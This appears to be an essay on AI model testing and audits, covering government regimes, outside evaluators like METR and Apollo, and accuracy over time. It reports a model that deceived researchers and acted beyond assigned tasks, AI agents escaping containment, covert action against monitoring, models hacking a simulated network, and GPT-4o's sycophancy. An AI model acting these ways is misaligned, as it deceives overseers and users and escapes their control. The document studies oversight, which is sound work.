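OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On September 28 it confirmed that it wouldn't, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Reuters, Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend.

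Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarizes a Wall Street Journal report in more detail. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. That would have made these faults more serious, because a person is less likely to be watching when such a model oversteps.

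This is good evidence that a company's own tests can change its decision, even about a model that was weeks from launch. But OpenAI both set the standard and judged whether the model met it. One shelved model also doesn't show how many others only just passed.

If a developer keeps revising a failed model until it passes the same tests, the eventual pass is weaker evidence than a pass on the first try.

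The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra are somewhat relevant to whether a model's answers deserve trust. An AI agent that falsely reports having checked the county's website gives the voter a bad reason to believe its answer. But a model that passed every test of honesty could still give her the old deadline if the page it checked was outdated.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a testing scheme.

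The agencies had to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are above the threshold and so count as "covered frontier models" under the order. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The public may therefore wait longer than 30 days.

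The order also states that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory license or permit for new models. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order still creates a government benchmark that can measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which a mandatory system would need.

The White House's framework for evaluating AI models met its August 1 deadline, but the White House wouldn't disclose its contents (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only a select group of companies knew the details. The framework was still unpublished on October 13 (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

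The best public account of the framework is Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which draws on people who attended or heard about White House meetings on it. They said the framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, and only those with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review. The model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to public release, which should make the results more relevant to what people end up using.

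Excluding open models is hard to defend on safety grounds. A company can withdraw a closed model if somebody finds a dangerous flaw after release, but it can't recall parameters that thousands of people have downloaded. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for an open model, provided the model is capable enough to be dangerous.

Events in June had already made the scheme look less voluntary than the order suggests. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that on June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public use. On June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch by July 8.

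The Center, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that the United States now effectively has a licensing system. The more conservative Foundation for American Innovation had reached the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026). They have a strong case, because a company that has watched the government take a rival's product off the market may not feel free to refuse a request. But this system lacks the published standards and appeals process that normally come with licensing.

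Older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the testing or include every leading developer.

### What Britain's cyber range measures

The UK government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 as a research body with no power to block a model's release. It tests leading models by agreement with their developers, and much of its work concerns dangerous capabilities.

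One of its tools is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, which the institute published on December 1, 2026, reports that both OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every run they completed. The testers had hardened the network and hadn't planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

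This kind of test has an unusually clear result because the model either gains control of the network or doesn't, so nobody has to judge whether an answer was fair or complete. However, the institute switched off the models' safeguards and left the network undefended, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore measures what the models could do under favorable conditions and is a poor guide to how often a ChatGPT user could break into a real company.

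This testing is an even poorer guide to whether the same models answer ordinary questions correctly. A low score is the reassuring result, and a model can get one simply by being weak. LFM3-1.7B, the very small model that seemed to decline most factual questions, would presumably fail to break into anything. A government could truthfully declare it safe in this respect, but that would not help a voter who needs to know her deadline.

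### Outside evaluators in Europe and a new center in New York

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. These duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

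The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter assess their models for loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also bring in qualified independent evaluators and report to the EU's AI Office by the time the model reaches the market.

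A company is exempt from the rule on independent evaluators if its model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through the process, or if the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The second exemption could matter a good deal because the field has so few experienced evaluators.

Failure has more formal consequences than in the United States or Britain. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the code sets no maximum error rate for ordinary answers. It lists a tendency to hallucinate among the properties that can contribute to a systemic risk, so a developer should consider it, but mainly because it could lead to some larger harm.

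New York State also plans to test models. In November 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul announced the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, which will check AI companies' work rather than rely on their claims (Shanklin, 2026, *New York will independently test AI models*). The center will independently test leading systems, conduct scientific research, and train AI safety experts (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*). Binghamton University will host it, and it will use computing power from the state's Empire AI program (News 12, 2026, *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems*).

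CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* reports that the center's researchers will examine whether AI systems are secure, whether people can manipulate them, and whether they can produce dangerous results or compromise privacy. A wrong dose or a wrong deadline could count as a dangerous result. A state center would also be well placed to test answers about New York's rules, since it could ask the offices that administer them for the correct answers. But the goals announced so far are closer to the British institute's than to those of an accuracy audit.

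### China's tests of content

In China, a company that offers a generative AI service to the public must assess the service's security and register it with the authorities if it could influence public opinion, which covers most chatbots. The assessment includes testing what the chatbot writes. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025, and explains how to carry out the assessment.

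The company, or a firm it hires, builds three banks of questions and draws a random sample from each.

| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Passing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

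The two refusal tests work well together because a model that declined everything would pass the first and fail the second. The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and culture, so a company can't pass both tests just by making its chatbot avoid those subjects.

A sample of 1,000 questions also separates good performance from bad fairly sharply. A chatbot that gave acceptable answers to 88 percent of a very large bank would reach 90 percent on the sample only about 3 percent of the time, while one at 92 percent would reach it about 99 percent of the time. But companies write the question banks and can prepare their models for those questions, so a model that scores well may do worse on questions from the public.

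The bigger problem for a reader is what counts as "acceptable". The main question bank covers 31 risks, including threats to "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. It must have at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others. An accurate account of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 would almost certainly fail, and a false account that matched the official line could pass. A pass is therefore evidence that a model's answers on political subjects match the state's views, which may or may not be true.

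Inaccuracy is also one of the 31 risks, but the standard applies it to services with high security needs, such as medical information and psychological counseling. An answer fails if it seriously conflicts with scientific common sense or mainstream understanding. This test should catch a chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of acetaminophen. It is less helpful where mainstream understanding is wrong, or where the government heavily influences what becomes mainstream.

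### What a pass says about ordinary answers

The four larger systems differ in who does the testing and in what happens afterward, but three of them mainly test for dangerous capabilities.

| | Who tests | What they test | When | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal agencies, with the developer's agreement | Mainly cyber capabilities | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access | No formal penalty, but the government has pressed companies to limit releases |
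| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, with the developer's agreement | Mainly dangerous capabilities | Before or after release | The developer decides |
| European Union | The developer and outside evaluators | Four systemic risks | Before release and during the model's life | The Commission can seek restrictions or impose fines |
| China | The company or a firm it hires, with official review | Content and refusals | Before public launch | No registration |

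It is sensible for governments to prioritize testing for dangerous capabilities over testing for accuracy. A model that helps someone shut down a hospital's computers could do more damage in an afternoon than thousands of wrong answers about a baseball player's age. Most buyers can switch to a more accurate chatbot, but they can't protect themselves from someone else's use of a dangerous one.

A cyber benchmark tests a model for only one kind of danger, whereas medicine regulators ask whether a drug works as well as whether it is dangerous. People who hear "the government tested this model before release" as they would "the government checked this medicine" can therefore mistake the test for a general seal of approval.

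Some Western rules do concern the truth of what AI systems produce. The US government's neutrality policy is one, but it applies only to models that the government buys. Medical device regulators can go further and require evidence that scan-reading software agrees with patients' true diagnoses before a company may sell it. This is practical for such a narrow system, but to test a general chatbot, a regulator would have to choose which subjects to cover and whose answers to accept.

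### Whether testing should be mandatory

In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment and "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). By early December, Congress had three serious proposals to consider. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

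The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both would leave the testing to independent organizations. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, used them. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but point out that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. For comparison, OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in about two months.

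The best reason for a legal requirement is that companies find promises hardest to keep when they matter most. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra meant giving up an improved product while competitors kept releasing theirs. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company, under certain conditions, to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Congressional Research Service identifies other weaknesses of a voluntary scheme: a major developer could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the problem.

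Recent promises have also lacked detail. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it gave no dates. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies agreed in December to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by January 31, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. After several AI agents had escaped containment, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, said that voluntary company reports "have proven insufficient". Arnold wants mandatory incident reporting and government power to investigate.

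Opponents worry first about delay. Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing* warns that limits on releases and exports could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. It also quotes OpenAI, which said when restricting GPT-5.6 that such a process shouldn't "become the long-term default". Delay also leaves users with an older model's errors while a replacement that could correct them is under review.

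The delay for GPT-5.6 was 12 days, which seems a short wait for checking a model that might be good at breaking into networks. A 30-day delay would be harder on a company that releases a new flagship every two months, though its engineers could keep working on the next one. A month's wait would be hard to justify for a small update that made a chatbot better at citing sources but no better at hacking. A law could exempt such updates, as the European code does for models similar to ones already assessed.

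Secrecy is a separate complaint, and a law could fix it without weakening testing. The government has good reasons to classify the questions in a cyber benchmark, since developers could train on published questions and attackers might learn from them. There seems to be much less reason to keep companies and the public from knowing which models the rules cover or how the government chooses trusted partners. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that much of the industry doesn't know these things. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that this secrecy favors the large companies that have seen the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) adds that Congress needs to see the framework to write good legislation.

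Tests also give outsiders no useful evidence if the questions, the threshold and the result are all secret. A user who hears that a model has passed cannot tell how much more to trust it.

The most serious objection is that the government could use testing to influence what models output. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a government able to hold up a company's revenue can extract concessions. It might first ask about hacking and later request answers friendlier to the government. The institute cites China's veto over the content of AI products. The Center for American Progress, which agrees with the institute on little else, fears that the administration could secretly demand changes to content as a condition of release. Neither offers evidence that this has happened in the United States. But the existing policy against "woke AI" in government purchases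 shows that the administration has views about what models should output, and a secret review would make such a demand hard to detect.

Testing only for dangerous capabilities offers some protection, because officials can't easily fail a model on a cyber range for its opinions. But an official with the power to delay a release can still ask for something unrelated to the test. The Center therefore wants Congress to allow only temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

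The same worry is a reason to be cautious about adding tests of truth to a licensing system. The danger is smallest for facts that a government creates, such as the number of days an Arizona voter has to fix her ballot, because anyone can compare the answer key with the published law. It is much greater for questions such as whether a president's policies have worked. A state could test chatbots on its own deadlines and publish their answers without having any power to stop a release, and voters could use the results to choose a chatbot.

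## Who does the testing and what access they get

An election office can test a chatbot on election deadlines without anyone's permission, by questioning the public version and comparing its answers with the law. But if a company claims that its model has no hidden dangerous abilities, or that its monitoring would catch a model acting against instructions, an outsider may need versions of the model, records or interviews that only the company can provide. The company then has a lot of influence over who tests the model and what they can find.

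### A hospital checks a vendor's figures

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which makes patient-record software for many American hospitals, built a model that warns staff when an inpatient seems likely to develop sepsis. Epic developed the first version using data from about 405,000 hospital visits and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

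Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, compared the model's scores with what happened during 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They got an AUC of 0.63. With alerts set to go off at a score of 6, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
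| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33 percent. Only 12 percent of its alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model classified 80 percent of stays correctly, but that figure is misleading because most patients don't get sepsis, and an alarm that never went off would have scored 93 percent.

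Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before relying on it. A different alert threshold would have let the hospital trade missed cases for false alarms but couldn't have raised the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Other outside tests of this version got different results from Michigan's. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83, so at worst the model did no better than chance and at best it matched Epic's highest figure.

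Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version used fixed weights, while the second is trained on local data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 for the second version, tested on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. That is much better than the first version, but the share of alerts that were correct was still low.

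Both findings can be true because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose 30 of 1,000 patients develop it. A model that catches 24 of them and wrongly flags a tenth of the other patients produces 24 true alerts and 97 false ones. Results also varied a good deal between hospitals, and the researchers advise each hospital to run its own test.

The Michigan team could test Epic's product because it had the product itself and records of what had happened to the patients, which most buyers lack. It didn't need the source code or a meeting with Epic's engineers.

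### What a tester can learn at each depth of access

AI companies can give outside testers much more access than the product provides. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. With black-box access, testers can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it computes for each token. White-box access adds full access to the model's internal activity and parameters, and lets testers train it further.

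The table applies these distinctions to the claims that a tester might want to check.

| What the tester gets | What it helps to establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | How often it errs on a set of questions, and whether its safeguards withstand particular attacks | What the model could do without those safeguards |
| A version without refusals or filters | Roughly how much dangerous help the model could give | Whether a more skilled tester could get more out of it |
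| Written reasoning and token probabilities | Whether a low score came from refusal or inability, and how likely a rare answer is | Whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer |
| Internal activity and parameters | Whether further training brings out abilities that questions alone didn't | How the company uses and monitors the model |
| Company records and staff | Whether the company published all its results and follows its own rules | Whether the records are complete and the staff candid |

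The second row matters when a chatbot refuses to answer. If it refuses 300 requests for help with a poison, a tester who has only the public product can't tell whether it was unable to answer or its safeguards prevented it from answering. Testing a version without safeguards can settle that, but the tester still needs the public product to find out how often its users would get the dangerous answer.

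Information about a company's own tests can be as valuable to outsiders as access to the model. They can interpret a published score better if they know whether it came from the model on sale or from a specially trained variant. They can also check whether the company reported favorable runs and left out unfavorable ones.

Charnock and colleagues group these options into three levels. Black-box access with little information might be enough for a minor update, while a big jump in ability would call for grey-box access and substantial information. They reserve white-box access and comprehensive information mainly for much larger jumps, or for cases where the release decision depends on the test. They think the levels match three standards in the European Union's code of practice, which requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without explaining what that means in practice.

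Testers also need time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, though some assessments have lasted more than 20 business days. A rushed tester may mistake a broken tool for a weakness in the model and conclude that the model can't do something dangerous. With more time, the tester can find the fault and rerun the test, which can prevent false alarms as well as missed dangers.

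Deeper access carries risks. Outsiders can sometimes work out a model's size and design from its token probabilities, and someone who can study the safety filters may learn how to get around them. A tester who works for several companies might unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, document rooms on company premises, and nondisclosure agreements. These should protect most secrets, but a nondisclosure agreement can stop a tester from publishing a finding that the public needs.

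### How much confidence an audit can support

Readers also need to know how much a tester took on trust. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of the leading developers. The audits would cover whole companies, because a model can do harm inside a company without ever being released, and because good test results don't show whether managers act on warnings.

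At the lowest level of auditing in the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess one system. At the next level, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the organization more broadly. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the top level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet meet the standard of the top level or the one just below it, and the proposal calls for research to make both possible.

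Two auditors could both write "we found no serious problem" even if one had only read a document the company wrote and the other had inspected its systems and interviewed its staff. Publishing each auditor's level of access would let readers tell these findings apart.

Under the proposal, an audit would also state the conditions under which its findings hold, and the findings would lapse automatically when those conditions change. This would suit chatbots well because they change often.

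Several of the proposal's contributors work at organizations such as Apollo Research and METR, which test AI companies, so they stand to benefit if the market for outside testing grows. They are also among the people who know best how little access outside testers usually get.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models. In October 2026 it reviewed the part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) about misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers or users don't want.

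Anthropic argued that catastrophic harm from misalignment was unlikely, partly because its models probably weren't very capable of acting covertly. It also argued that the misalignment it knew about would probably do little harm, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behavior would probably have been noticed. If a model misbehaved in some situations, Anthropic thought monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It listed limitations too, including that its models might be better at acting covertly or recognizing tests than it believed.

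Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They relied much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well.

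METR's agreement depends mostly on the model's limited capabilities, since nobody is sure how well Anthropic has trained it. METR's judgment may be right, but it gives little reassurance about a more capable model, even if Anthropic trains and monitors that model in the same way.

Jurkovic and colleagues also judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk, had it existed. A test gives little support to a reassuring conclusion if a higher risk would have produced much the same result. They could therefore agree that the risk was low and still reject much of the report's argument for that conclusion.

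The private version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led the reviewers to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An expert who read only the public version, however carefully, would probably have trusted the safeguards too much.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR made only minor changes after getting the company's comments. The changes didn't alter any conclusions. In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion that there was very little catastrophic risk from the company's models automating research.

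METR's access has varied widely between reviews. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it saw redacted and unredacted drafts, received written answers, and interviewed staff. For the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. The October review involved less access than either, although the models had become much more capable by then.

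### More access and less published evidence

Five days before that review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The company gave six METR staff equipment, office space and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR was already using deeper access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had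 between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. The public therefore can't check most of the reasoning behind those conclusions. METR could publish the conclusions and disclose that the redactions existed, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

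Private evidence mattered in a companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public report said that AI was making research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two in the private version and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was consistent with that number, but few readers would have guessed how close it was to two.

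Anthropic has a reasonable case for confidentiality. It says some safety information could help malicious people, and details of its training and computing are commercially sensitive. It also says outside assessment lets it be accountable for decisions whose evidence it can't publish in full. It described the redactions in the November assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Someone who worries that AI is advancing too fast might well want such information to stay secret, even if Anthropic also has commercial reasons for withholding it.

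Brundage and colleagues agree that not everything should be published, since many details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. They compare AI auditors to financial auditors, who inspect private accounts and publish conclusions that investors can use.

Accountants have settled rules for deciding what counts as revenue, but nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI model would try to escape human control, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She adds that companies rarely make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and argues that the field can't develop safety standards while it relies on opaque judgment. Much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's researchers and Anthropic's own were very unsure how to put it together. Other experts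 could have helped if they had been able to see it.

A compromise would be to give a second team the same access as METR and publish where the two teams disagree. The public still couldn't weigh the evidence, but it could see how much the conclusion depends on who is judging. For now, an outsider who accepts METR's verdict has to rely almost entirely on METR's judgment, because she can't see most of the reasons behind it. METR's independence therefore matters more than it would if the evidence were public.

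### What can compromise a tester

Anthropic chose METR and can end its access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No." METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that accounting rules would probably disqualify METR, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have a conflict of interest.

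Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges replies that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. This is an important difference, because a bank can't remove its regulator. METR can still inform the public, and so far it has published conclusions that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. That is fairly good evidence of independent judgment, but it doesn't show what METR would do if it risked losing all future access over a harsh finding.

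Payment is a more familiar threat to an evaluator's independence. METR took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, although it received free use of the company's models, mostly for analyzing data. The lack of payment removes the simplest incentive to please the client, but METR still depends on access, which an evaluator of unreleased models needs as much as money.

Companies can also influence what testers write. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible. METR relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit, and then approved the final text. A company can legitimately use such a review to correct a wrong date or remove a secret. But readers who see only the final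 text can't tell whether the company corrected errors or softened criticism.

OpenAI's agreements with evaluators handle some of this better. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI arranged assessments with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for Apollo, which is sending a team of six for four months. Apollo will look for evidence that OpenAI's models work covertly against their developers and assess whether the company could detect such behavior. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

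A more troubling term bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from one employee's mistake or grudge, but it also means an engineer could describe a serious problem to Apollo and the public might not hear the details. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which should make a refusal embarrassing.

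Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments and approves of the evaluators, but thinks the terms fall short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. He also thinks the role of Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, looks much like contract work. The main audience for Goodfire's findings will be OpenAI's own researchers. The findings may well make the models safer, but private findings don't give users a reason to trust the product.

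### Proposed remedies

Under Anthropic's published criteria, its evaluators need expertise and shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Publishing criteria lets critics check the evaluators a company picks against them. METR seems to meet the financial criteria, but it is harder to say whether an organization that needs a company's offices and internal tools is operationally independent of it.

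Brundage and colleagues would go much further. They want auditors to disclose financial relationships and to wait for a period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard contract terms that make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. An accreditation program would certify auditors, with separate endorsements for specialties such as security. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies, would supervise them and could take away their accreditation.

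Accreditation would help buyers and journalists who can't judge a tester's competence, but it could shut out small groups with good methods and little money for paperwork. Strict rules about social ties would have a similar effect, since the field is small and many of its experts have worked together. It would make sense to change contract terms and money first, because that doesn't disqualify anyone who can do the work.

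Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Developers could, for example, pay into a common fund that hires the testers. A tester could then criticize one developer without losing its income, but the industry would still be paying, so outsiders would need to control the fund. A clearinghouse could assign testers to models and keep a public record of what access each tester requested and received.

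Testing several companies in one exercise brings some of the same benefits. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Readers can more easily notice that one company has withheld something if three others have disclosed it.

### When an assessment becomes a formality

A company can satisfy a requirement for outside assessment without learning much or changing anything. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". New York City's hiring law is nearly an example of this, since it requires a bias audit but sets no passing score.

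Their safeguard is to let auditors choose their own measures and change the scope of an audit as problems emerge, rather than have them confirm that the company ran the tests it had picked. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, says in the EconoTimes article that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. People with access can still miss a problem if they don't know what to look for.

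Cotra thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" because the science of loss-of-control risk is so young. An auditor can confirm that a company ran its alignment tests as promised, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. A certificate based on such an audit could make people more confident without good reason.

Her objection is much weaker for ordinary factual errors, which testers already know how to count. Audits of the kind Brundage and colleagues propose would cover harm from unreliable performance, so a developer's accuracy figures could be among the first things auditors check. When OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's published hallucination rate on launch day, an auditor with access to the test records could have found out which version produced each number, how many times OpenAI had run the test, and whether the lower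 figure described the model people were using.

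## Testing after release

A company can report an accuracy figure honestly, and the figure can still mislead someone who reads it three months later, because the system may have changed since the test.

### Why a test result expires

The company may have changed the model since it was tested. ChatGPT's default model was called GPT-5 Instant both before and after October 3, 2025, when a new version replaced the one from August. OpenAI reports that its work on the update cut poor responses in conversations about mental distress by 65 to 80 percent. A critic who quoted August results in November would have made the model look worse than it was, so bad results can become outdated as well as good ones. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists similar October 2026 updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which also kept their names.

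A chatbot also follows hidden instructions, called a system prompt, which the company can change within hours. If the chatbot searches the web, its answers depend on which pages the search engine finds that day.

What users ask also changes over time. OpenAI noticed in 2025 that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than a year earlier, so a sample of questions from 2024 would have contained too few requests for such advice to reflect how people used it in 2025.

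Finally, a chatbot's correct answer can become wrong when the facts change. This happened when Arizona changed its deadline for fixing a ballot signature and a chatbot, which no one had updated, kept giving the old one.

How long a test result stays valid therefore depends on the subject. A good score on the boiling points of metals should hold until the model or its instructions change, but a good score on election deadlines may be out of date after the next legislative session.

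### How GPT-4o became too agreeable

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Such a model is a bad source even when it is right. Its agreement is almost no evidence for a view, because it might have agreed with the opposite view as well.

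OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The company thinks this and several other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

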